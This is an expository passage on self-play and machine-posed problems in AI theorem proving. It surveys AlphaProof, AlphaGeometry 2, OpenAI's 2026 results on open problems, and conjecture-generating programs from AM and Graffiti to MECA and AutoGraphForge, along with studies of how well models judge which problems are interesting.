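A checker does not prevent repetition or poor choice of problems. Lean was checking every proof when the copying in *CompassPlay* occurred, and also when problems drifted towards either-or statements, a drift that Bailey and colleagues' Guide reduced. A checker also cannot teach a solver if a fixed wrong idea keeps it from ever finding a correct proof.

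Checking proofs in Lean would limit the damage from wrong replacement rules. A solver that had overcorrected would write proofs that Lean rejects, so it could no longer prove some theorems it once could, but no false theorems would be accepted. The loop can repair that loss only if the proposer writes problems of the affected kind, and when Chauhan and colleagues prompted their proposer for such problems, it wrote none.

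## Large systems and where their problems came from

Most of the self-play loops described so far trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and many stalled within a few rounds. The systems that set records in mathematics used far more computation, and some have settled questions that had been open for decades. Their success is evidence for self-play only if they learned from problems they had posed themselves.

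### AlphaProof's training problems

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, is the large system closest to AlphaZero. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), its network has only 3 billion parameters, no more than the models in the smaller experiments. It counts as large because of its training, which took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). Preparing the training problems took about 100,000 more.

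AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. A position consists of the current assumptions and the goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short Lean command that carries out one step. Each tactic costs a point, so shorter proofs score better. The network reads the position, suggests tactics and estimates T, the number of steps left. The search then gives the position the value

0.99ᵀ⁻¹

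A position one step from the end is worth 1, one 11 steps away is worth 0.90, and one 51 steps away is worth 0.61.

Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. The search rates such a position by its hardest goal and works on that goal first, as if an opponent had chosen it. Laurent and Platzer worried about having infinitely many possible actions. In practice, the search limits them by having a pretrained network suggest six tactics for each new position, and six more only after about 2,150 visits. It never commits to a move, because there is no opponent to reply, and it stops when it finds a proof or a disproof or runs out of budget.

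AlphaZero started from random play, but AlphaProof's network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Hubert and colleagues, like Laurent and Platzer, think board-game self-play does not carry over directly to mathematics because of the supply of tasks. Every Go position can be reached from the same empty board, but no single mathematical statement leads to all the others, so AlphaProof needed a large stock of statements to start from.

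DeepMind built AlphaProof's stock of problems from about 1 million that people had written in ordinary language. A specially trained version of its language model Gemini translated these into about 80 million Lean statements. Researchers first trained the translator on some 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand, and later added machine translations that a low-compute version of AlphaProof could prove equivalent to an expert's. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator was correct on a single attempt for 60 percent of 50 sample Olympiad problems, but for only a third of those in combinatorics.

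Wrong translations stayed in the training set, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can prove or disprove. The set has about 80 versions of each human problem on average, so it probably includes millions of problems that nobody meant to pose. Hubert and colleagues remark that some of these were interesting in their own right. Their results do not show how much AlphaProof learned from these accidental problems and how much from the faithful translations.

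A program called the matchmaker chooses which statement AlphaProof attempts next, and half the time it assigns a disproof instead of a proof. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists the weights it uses to choose statements. A statement that AlphaProof has barely tried, or proves only sometimes, has weight 1. The weight is 0.1 for a statement it has repeatedly failed to settle, 0.001 for one it has proved twelve times in a row, and 0 for one it has disproved. The difficulty reward gives a proposer a similar preference, but the matchmaker also keeps returning to problems that AlphaProof has never solved and allows longer searches for them.

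AlphaProof trains its network only on completed proofs and disproofs, and discards failed searches. Over the training run, the share of undecided statements and the amount of search needed both fell steadily. The final version solved about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not do even with far more simulations. AlphaProof learned from proofs it generated itself, but the problems came from people, except where translation accidentally changed them.

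### Practice built around one hard problem

AlphaProof practises on machine-posed problems when ordinary search fails. Hubert and colleagues call this two-stage method test-time reinforcement learning because the system trains after it receives a problem to solve.

1. Gemini writes variants of the target problem. It works from a set of 791 example pairs that illustrate ways of changing a problem, such as simplifying it, generalizing it, proposing a lemma or looking for an analogy. A second program alters the assumptions and goals mechanically. Promising variants, for example those that closely resemble the target, then serve as the starting point for more, for up to 15 rounds. The result is hundreds of thousands of statements for one target, and each has to be well formed in Lean but need not be true.
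2. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the target and its variants with the same method as in the main training. It stops when it proves the target.

One Olympiad problem from 2020 shows what useful variants might look like. It takes four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1

A simpler variant would use three numbers instead of four. A lemma variant would be to prove that aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d², which follows from a standard inequality between averages and removes the awkward exponents. These variants are illustrations, not AlphaProof's own. AlphaProof's proof of the original problem uses the same standard inequality, and an automatic tactic then finishes the algebra.

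The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks that Hubert and colleagues kept out of training. The Olympiad set has 258 problems and excludes geometry, and the Putnam set has 189.

| Computation per problem | miniF2F-test | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
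| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Training on variants added about 15 points on each of the two harder sets. The gain varied widely by subject. In number theory, the Putnam score rose from 39.5 to 66.7 percent, while the Olympiad combinatorics score rose only from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The score on the 20 Putnam geometry problems fell slightly.

At 500 TPU-days per problem, the Olympiad set alone took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than all of AlphaProof's main training, and yielded roughly 38 additional solutions.

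It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the variants, since the longest run used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search it is compared with. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, had already added 10.5 points on the Olympiad set and 11.5 on the Putnam set. If scores had kept rising at that rate per tenfold increase, another thousandfold would have added about 12 and 13.5 points. This assumption is generous, because a fixed network may never suggest the step a proof needs, however long the search runs. Hubert and colleagues found that results depended on the number and quality of the variants, which suggests that the variants contributed to the gain. A 500-day search without training would be a fairer comparison.

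The method's best-known success came at the Olympiad in July 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants of each problem it solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

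Experts wrote the Lean statements of those problems by hand. Three of the problems AlphaProof solved asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini supplied 500 guesses for each. In ten-minute searches, AlphaProof refuted 99 percent of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98 percent for another, but only 7 percent for the hardest.

Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof uses a network to guide a search, trains the network on what the search finds, and settles results by exact rules. But it has no opponent to supply the next exercise, so its problems come from people in the main training and from Gemini at test time. Gemini's role resembles that of Bailey and colleagues' proposer, except that Gemini isn't rewarded for writing better variants. Gemini also doesn't conjecture freely, because every variant descends from a question that a person asked. Resemblance to that question helps decide which variants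 are used to produce more, and the practice ends once the question is answered, so nobody needs to judge whether a variant is worth proving in its own right.

### Geometry theorems from a program

AlphaGeometry 2, the geometry program at the 2024 Olympiad, is a better case for machine-made problems. Google DeepMind trained its language model from scratch on synthetic data, ten times as much as its predecessor used. The method comes from the first AlphaGeometry. A program draws random figures, a symbolic engine works out everything that follows from each one, and every consequence becomes a theorem with a proof. This is close to Minimo's hindsight relabelling.

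AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83 percent of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, and it solved the 2024 problem in 19 seconds. Besides a larger training set, the new system had a much faster symbolic engine and a new way of combining searches.

The program that draws the figures learns nothing and ignores what the solver finds hard, so this is not self-play in the sense used here. It does show that a large system can learn to solve problems written by people by training on problems generated by a machine. But olympiad geometry suits this approach unusually well. It has few kinds of objects, and an engine can mechanically list the consequences of a figure, so the difficulty of the theorems hardly needs managing. A random generator of statements in number theory would mostly produce trivial or false ones, much as Laurent and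 Platzer expected of random programs.

### Provers that propose their own lemmas

ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which solved nearly all of the miniF2F benchmark, writes conjectures while working on a problem. In the most compute-intensive of its three settings, a proposer produces thousands of statements about the problem, such as the claim that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. The solver spends days trying to prove them. The system stores the proved statements in a library of lemmas and gives the solver those that seem most useful for its final attempts.

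Seed-Prover's conjectures help because the solver can read and cite them, whereas AlphaProof's variants help only by changing the network. Seed-Prover therefore has the growing library that Minimo lacked, but only for one problem at a time. A better score in this setting is evidence about searching with lemmas, but little evidence about whether posing conjectures during training makes a better solver.

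DeepSeek-Prover-V2 comes closer to posing its own problems. A general language model splits a hard theorem into smaller claims, a prover tries to prove them one by one, and the claims and their proofs become training data. The claims still derive from theorems that people supplied. Bailey and colleagues started their self-play from a model of this family, so some of that model's skill may already have come from machine-written intermediate steps.

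### OpenAI's open problems

In early 2026, OpenAI tested a model on First Proof, a set of ten much harder, research-level problems written by leading experts. After feedback from specialists, OpenAI judged that at least five of the model's proofs were very likely correct (*first proof submissions*, 2026).

By August an internal version of OpenAI's next model, Astra, had produced ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's model Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to half of them within a day. thezvi concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right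 question and letting the model work. On this account, part of the achievement was that people picked problems that were within reach.

They had sometimes done much more than that. One of the ten results concerns how quickly the chance that players sharing quantum states win every round of a game falls as they play more rounds at once. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least at a polynomial rate, but left open whether it falls exponentially. In remarks that thezvi reprints, Yuen says that Astra's proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped, then uses techniques from neighbouring fields to get past the limits of that paper's strategy.

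The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, one for each problem the model solved or advanced. The table uses the breakdown in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), published four days after the release.

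| Outcome | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Solved or advanced | 9 percent of about 4,000 | 372 |
| Solved in full | 63 percent of 372 | 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27 percent of 372 | 100 |
| Complete Lean proof supplied | 42 percent of 372 | 156 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 21 percent of 372 | 78 |

Leech and colleagues count at least three results that they consider worthy of a Fields Medal, and 90 that answer questions on a list of the 500 most important open problems, though AI systems drew up that list. The average result used as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computation cost $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) adds in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This process,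 as described, does not resemble AlphaProof's days of special training for each problem.

The results without a Lean proof depend on readers to find mistakes. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues call this normal for research mathematics. Even for the results with Lean proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

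OpenAI promised better citations in future releases, which is a partial admission that it had not given enough credit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advise the company described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". They had also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, because outsiders cannot examine the systems behind the proofs. OpenAI replied that it needs such tests to develop the tools.

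### Results without a comparison

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* covers the computation used, the Lean proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not how the company trained the model. The model may have practised on human problems with checkable answers, on problems it wrote itself, or on both. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, credits human teachers, arguing that the companies have paid mathematicians for two years to write down how they think. OpenAI's statement neither supports nor contradicts his inference.

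These accounts fit the October results equally well. Measuring what self-posed training contributes would require training the same model with and without it and testing both versions on the same problems. Dong and Ma did this on a small scale by running expert iteration from STP's starting model. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and outsiders cannot run the experiment because they do not have access to the model.

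The test problems cannot fill the gap. All of the roughly 4,000 came from questions people had already asked, so they measure how well a model answers questions. A model could do well on them whether it had practiced extensively on problems it posed itself or not at all.

The release weakens one earlier argument for self-play, that open problems give a solver almost no training signal. Dong and Ma found that fewer than 0.2 percent of the unproved statements yielded a correct proof. OpenAI's model solved or advanced about 9 percent of a far harder list, mostly with one prompt each, so the signal is no longer that sparse for a strong model. Dong and Ma's other argument, that there are too few open problems to train on, has held up better. The list is still short, and only about 156 of the results came with complete Lean proofs, which are reliable enough to train on. AlphaProof, by comparison,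 trained on 80 million statements.

### Silver's case and Brown's remark

David Silver led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers and is the last-named author of the AlphaProof paper. In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that human data in fields such as mathematics and coding is running out, and that the most valuable new ideas lie beyond what people already understand. They conclude that AI systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which they say started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

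Those hundred million are proofs, though, and the problems behind them came from people. AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can go beyond the human solutions it started from, as the original AlphaGo went beyond the human games it first learned from, but it is much weaker evidence that a system can do without human questions. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on more than this evidence supports. The AlphaProof paper is more cautious. It says that research mathematics requires building new theories as well as solving problems, and it lists a sense of what is interesting or beautiful among the open questions.

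Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar distinction after the ten results in August. In a remark that Alberto quotes, he wrote "We still haven't solved math" and "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". This is an informal judgement about one model, but OpenAI would have gained from him saying the opposite.

Brown also said at the time that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and had no Millennium Prize problems "yet". That changed within weeks, when the company published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. His remark about conjectures is harder to call outdated, because in the October release the model was given problems to solve and was never asked to pose any.

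## Are machine-posed conjectures worth proving?

Noam Brown's remark that Astra was not posing interesting new conjectures was about one model. Other programs have posed conjectures since the 1970s, and mathematicians have proved some of them. The record of these programs gives some idea of what self-play would need in order to succeed at the research version of the proposal.

### Good practice and good conjectures

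A problem can be good for training without being a good conjecture, and vice versa. A good training problem is one the solver can solve with effort and learn from, while a good conjecture is one whose proof or disproof matters to other mathematicians.

In topology, the interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, so the interior of an open set is the set itself. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) trained a solver on machine-written statements about interiors and report that it got better at proving theorems in that area. A solver that proves the fact about open sets only some of the time can learn from it how to work with the definitions. Mathematicians would gain nothing from another proof, because the fact is a standard textbook exercise.

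The Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions is the opposite case. It concerns maps that send a point (x, y) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x and y, such as (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures roughly how much the map stretches area near each point. For this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (u − v², v), undoes the original. The conjecture states that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by a polynomial map.

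In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the model Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample in three dimensions, which disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, adds that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which remained open in November. The two-dimensional case is a very good conjecture but, like Goldbach's, a poor training problem for any solver that fails every attempt at it.

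Whether a problem is useful for training depends on the current solver, but mathematicians value a conjecture according to what they want to know. For example, a stronger solver could start learning from the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture without the conjecture becoming more important to mathematicians.

### AM and what its author supplied

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and built new ones without trying to prove anything. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, placed small tasks in a queue, and AM always carried out the task with the best supporting reasons.

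AM discovered prime numbers this way. It had found that numbers could be written as sums of smaller numbers, and it treated multiplication as analogous to addition. When it found that some numbers above 1 were not products of two smaller ones, one of its rules led it to define the set of exceptions, which are the primes.

Each concept had a worth rating, which fell slowly over time and rose whenever the rules found something interesting about the concept. AM used the ratings to choose which concepts to give more attention and which it could delete when memory ran out. Lenat's 1977 abstract states that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, gives a lower count. Of about 200 new concepts, 130 were acceptable, meaning a mathematician might have considered them, and only about two dozen of those were significant.

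The other 60 or 70 were useless. One operation tested whether two sets were equal and then inserted the answer into a third set, so that {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} produced {False, 5, 6}. Nearly all of these failures ended up rated far below the successes.

Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat worked out a small theory of these numbers and later learned that Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. The other was a geometric use of Goldbach's conjecture, in which any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles of prime degree.

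Nobody guided AM during the runs that Lenat reported, but he may have influenced its results through the rules he gave it. He called these rules "compiled hindsight" because they came from mathematicians' experience, and admitted that an author might unconsciously write a rule that leads to something they already know. Lenat also had to develop the best results by hand.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected in *AM* that the techniques of Lenat's program were obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat conceded that the roughly 240 separate rules described in print were closer to 150 pieces of code, some very large. This made it hard for others to tell which rule had done what.

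The same year, Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed much of AM's success to how it represented concepts. AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, and small changes to such programs often produce something meaningful. For instance, a program that checks whether two lists have the same length amounts to a definition of equality between numbers. On this account, AM found so much elementary mathematics partly because elementary mathematics is easy to write in Lisp, and AM's sense of what was interesting deserves less credit.

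The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes. In the few experiments Lenat had run, removing the concept of equality stopped AM from discovering numbers, while giving every concept the same initial worth made it noticeably worse but didn't stop it. These results suggest that the worth ratings mattered less than the starting concepts and rules, but they don't separate the effect of the rules from that of the Lisp representation. Ritchie (1991) noted in *Learning from am* that very little later work had built on AM.

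### Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, produced conjectures that other mathematicians worked on. It proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Programs of this kind fit inequalities to a stored collection of graphs and then filter the results (Pastorek, 2026, *AutoGraphForge*).

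One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the radius of a connected graph is never larger than its independence number. The radius is the smallest number of steps within which some point can reach all the others, and the independence number is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. In a ring of five points, both are 2. Erdős, Saks and Sós proved the conjecture in 1986.

Graffiti filtered its conjectures with the Dalmatian heuristic, which discards a new inequality if an accepted one is never weaker and sometimes stronger. Suppose the program has accepted that the independence number is at most n − ν, where n is the number of points and ν is the largest number of lines no two of which share a point, and a new candidate gives the bound n − 1. The table compares the two bounds on graphs with four points.

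| Graph | Independence number | Accepted bound, n − ν | Candidate, n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points, each joined only to a central one | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Four points in a row | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Any connected graph with at least one line has ν of 1 or more, so the candidate never gives a better limit and the program discards it. The rule ensures that each conjecture adds information about the stored graphs, but not that anyone wants that information. Fajtlowicz largely addressed this by choosing quantities that graph theorists already studied.

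Mathematicians have proved many conjectures from Graffiti and its successors and refuted others. In 1995 Brewster, Dinneen and Faber published new counterexamples and proofs after testing Graffiti's conjectures by computer. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) add in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that some of the patterns Graffiti found were later useful in chemistry, where graphs represent molecules.

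The Ramanujan Machine, which its developers published in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π. One of its results was

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …))))

Stopping the fraction at the 8 gives 3.78443, and the left side is 3.78442. The program generated very many fractions of this type, compared their values with simple expressions in the constants, and kept the matches that still held when recalculated to many more digits. A random number between 0 and 1 agrees with a given value to ten decimal places about once in ten billion tries. A large search can therefore produce false matches at ten digits but almost never at a hundred.

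This test is good at removing false formulas, but it doesn't prove the ones that remain. Burtsev and colleagues call the formulas surprisingly simple. Much of the formulas' appeal comes from the search, which covered only short expressions in constants that people already cared about.

### Statements like those in a library

LeanConjecturer uses a language model instead of hand-written rules. Onda and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model forty files from Mathlib, Lean's library, and asked it to write as many theorems as possible that were similar but not identical to those in each file. They fed new statements back in for up to 15 rounds. They then ran three tests on each statement.

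| Stage | Statements left | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes a statement | 12,289 | 100 percent |
| Lean can read it | 10,950 | 89 percent |
| A library search finds no existing theorem that proves it | 4,130 | 34 percent |
| The automatic tactic aesop cannot prove it | 3,776 | 31 percent |

Onda and colleagues call the 3,776 statements in the last row non-trivial. By this definition, "every set is open" is non-trivial, because it is false in most spaces and so no tactic can prove it. They say they have not determined whether these statements are true. They then used a stronger prover to look for proofs and verified several theorems about weaker versions of openness.

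Onda and colleagues' pipeline counts statements that aesop can prove as trivial, but keeps them for training. Producing many statements was easy. One Mathlib file containing a single theorem led to 412 new ones, of which 108 were readable and could not be proved by aesop.

### Conjectures with part of a proof

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard. A conjecture should be precise, have a plausible route to a proof or refutation, be valuable whether it turns out true or false, and contain an unresolved part. The system starts from published papers or broad open problems and develops each statement together with arguments that partly support it, called mechanisms.

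The system records what each mechanism requires, what it establishes and what gap remains. In one example, two optimization methods take a step from the same point. Each method relies on a function whose curvature affects where the step lands. If the first function's curvature is at least μ and the two curvatures differ by at most ε, the landing points differ by at most ε/μ times the length of the second method's step. With μ = 2, ε = 0.1 and a step of length 1 for the second method, the landing points are at most 0.05 apart. The argument holds only if both steps stay inside the region where the curvature assumptions apply, so the system records that condition as the gap.

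Some model agents propose mechanisms, and others check them. Another agent, which doesn't see the mechanisms, then tries to prove or refute the conjecture directly. The system discards restatements, immediate consequences of known results and any conjecture it can already prove or refute.

Long and colleagues first tested whether the system could arrive at results that mathematicians had published. They chose 20 papers published after 2023 and, for each one, gave the system seven earlier background papers. An evaluator compared the system's best conjecture with the published result. The baseline drafted a conjecture and revised it five times.

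| Part of the score | Maximum | MECA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical setting | 20 | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| Assumptions | 15 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Main conclusion | 30 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Rates and constants | 20 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Where the result stops holding | 15 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 69.0 | 48.0 |

This is a sensible measure of worth, because somebody cared enough about each result to prove and publish it. However, the choice of background papers already pointed the system towards the right question. Some of the target papers may also have been in the language model's training data, even though Long and colleagues kept them out of its instructions.

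In the second test, an automated prover had five hours for each of 100 new conjectures. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of the unresolved cases to the difficulty of the mathematics and the other 10 to flaws such as missing assumptions. They acknowledge that a successful proof does not show that a conjecture was good, since easy statements are quick to prove. The test shows that most of the conjectures were clear enough to work on, but not whether mathematicians wanted the answers.

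### A loop that is not yet closed

Pastorek's AutoGraphForge continues the Graffiti tradition and aims to join four steps: conjecturing, refuting, formalizing in Lean and proving. Pastorek lists the ways in which programs like this fail. A conjecture may hold for the stored graphs but be false in general, or it may be true but already known or trivial. It may also fit the data with a clutter of terms, as in

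α ≤ 0.31Δ + 0.42ν − 0.07m + 1.8

where α is the independence number, Δ is the largest number of lines at any point and m is the total number of lines. An apparent counterexample to a well-established result usually means that the program has miscalculated something.

AutoGraphForge compares each inequality with 559 known relations and their combinations to catch results that aren't new. For instance, let κ be the smallest number of points whose removal disconnects a graph, λ the smallest number of lines whose removal does so, and δ the smallest number of lines at any point. The program rejects κ ≤ ½δ + ½λ because it is the average of two known results, κ ≤ δ and κ ≤ λ.

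The program then looks for a counterexample among 348,207 stored graphs, including every connected graph with two to nine points, before trying random graphs and special search methods. It adds any counterexample to the much smaller set of graphs it uses to generate its next conjectures. Five parallel runs ended with 8,281 conjectures. Counterexamples from other runs refuted 1,413 of these, and removing 346 duplicates left 6,522.

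Pastorek examined the 100 survivors that were exact for the most graphs. Of these, 49 were known results, two followed from stronger survivors and one had a pointless condition. The remaining 48 were not known to be trivial or false, but they may still be uninteresting. Pastorek found many trivial statements among the survivors that the filter had marked as new.

Pastorek proved two of the new conjectures by hand. One is that the annihilation number is never larger than the edge-cover number in graphs where every point has the same number of lines, r. The annihilation number is the largest k for which the k smallest line counts add up to no more than the total number of lines. With n points, that total is rn/2 and the k smallest counts add up to rk, so k is at most n/2. The edge-cover number is the fewest lines that touch every point. Each line touches two points, so this number is at least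 n/2.

The conjecture is true and has a short proof, but Pastorek does not consider either result a deep theorem. A proof this simple would still make the conjecture a reasonable training problem, since a problem can be useful for training without being mathematically deep.

Pastorek says that nobody has yet run the program's provers on the 6,522 surviving conjectures. The program can translate conjectures into Lean and is connected to two language-model provers, but these have proved only two trivial test statements, such as that the smallest number of lines at a point is at most the largest. Pastorek expects proving the conjectures to be the hardest stage, because the provers did not train on many of the quantities involved. If the full system works, it will show which conjectures are true, but choosing among thousands of true ones will still require some measure of how interesting they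 are.

### Rating the interest of a problem

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) compared language models with people as judges of how interesting a mathematics problem is. Sixty-three people with college mathematics experience, recruited online, rated school competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. Each rated ten problems and had to think about each for at least a minute. Twelve language models rated the same problems, most of them 20 times each. A separate survey asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting.

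The models agreed fairly well with people's average ratings. Mishra and colleagues measured agreement by R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models, compared with 0.72 between one half of the people and the other.

The results were different for the spread of ratings. If half the people rate a problem 20 and the other half 80, a model that always answers 50 gets the average right but matches no one's rating. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is 30. The table gives the average distance for the competition problems.

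| Comparison with people's ratings | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Other people | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B, the closest single model | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| o3 | 21.9 |
| Best pool of several models | 9.1 |

Mishra and colleagues found the best pool by trying every combination of the twelve models, which could have produced a lucky match. But when they chose pools using some of the problems and tested them on others, the distance was still about 9.1.

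Models' ratings of interest also followed difficulty more closely than people's did. Difficulty explained an average of 47 percent of the variation in one person's interest ratings, compared with at least 90 percent for the reasoning models. Rewarding a proposer for difficulty would encourage it to equate difficulty with interest. People and models also gave different reasons. The Olympiad contestants disagreed widely about how much each factor mattered, while most models gave the same one or two answers in nearly all of 50 attempts.

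The last experiment is the most relevant to self-play. Three models wrote 90 problems, and Mishra and colleagues removed the invalid ones by hand. Thirty new participants, who did not know models had written the problems, gave them average scores of 59 to 63 out of 100, with no significant difference between the models. So models can write school problems that people find fairly interesting.

But models that agreed with people about human-written problems did not reliably agree with them about machine-written ones. On the machine-written problems, the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which was not statistically significant with so few problems. A proposer trained to score well with such a judge would produce the kind of problem that the judge rates unreliably. The study also included no research conjectures and no research mathematicians, so it provides little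 evidence about whether models can recognize a conjecture worth years of work.

### Can a system learn taste?

One position is that interest is learnable, either from human ratings or from usefulness in later proofs. The pooled models support the first idea, at least for school problems. The second needs no ratings at all. Suppose a lemma takes 30 steps to prove and u later proofs need it. Without the lemma, those proofs spend 30u steps on it. With the lemma, they spend 30 steps once and one more each time they cite it, so the saving is

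30u − (30 + u)

Using the lemma ten times saves 260 steps, while using it only once adds one step. A system could calculate this score for every lemma it proves and reward the proposer accordingly.

The result depends on which later proofs count. If they include the system's own theorems, a useless lemma can score well by supporting many useless theorems. AM had a similar problem when it kept composing the operation of composition with itself. Counting only proofs of theorems that people care about avoids this, but then people are the ones judging what matters. Bailey and colleagues' Guide relied on human judgment in this way, through human-written targets and a hand-tuned rubric. Chen and Li's diversity measure would not help, because it rewards reaching many different theorems whether or not any of them matters.

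Burtsev and colleagues argue instead that whether a question is interesting depends on a community's purposes. They say that questions come from practical problems, neighbouring fields or a theory's own development, and that AI systems have too little access to this context to have taste. Most machine conjectures, they write, are trivial, known or false, and experts still choose which to pursue. They wrote this in June 2026, before AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled other famous problems, but most of the results Liu lists for the following months answered questions people had posed.

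The Jacobian conjecture supports their view. Its two- and three-dimensional statements look almost identical, yet experts care much more about one of them. Liu makes a similar point about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where a breakdown caused by an outside force is less interesting than one that happens without it. In both examples, the wording of the statements doesn't show which is more interesting.

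However, mathematicians write down why they care about a problem, and a language model can read their reasons. MECA's partial success at recovering published results suggests that the literature contains some of these reasons. Even Burtsev and colleagues propose using AI to rank problems by criteria that researchers choose. A model trained on the literature might recognize a good question in an established field. It would be much less reliable at judging questions that open new fields, because the literature would not yet contain the reasons for caring about them.

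Neither scores nor ratings directly test whether a conjecture is worth proving. Fajtlowicz put Graffiti's conjectures to a more demanding test by showing them to mathematicians, who were free to ignore them. MECA's 54 unresolved conjectures and AutoGraphForge's 6,522 surviving ones could be tested the same way.
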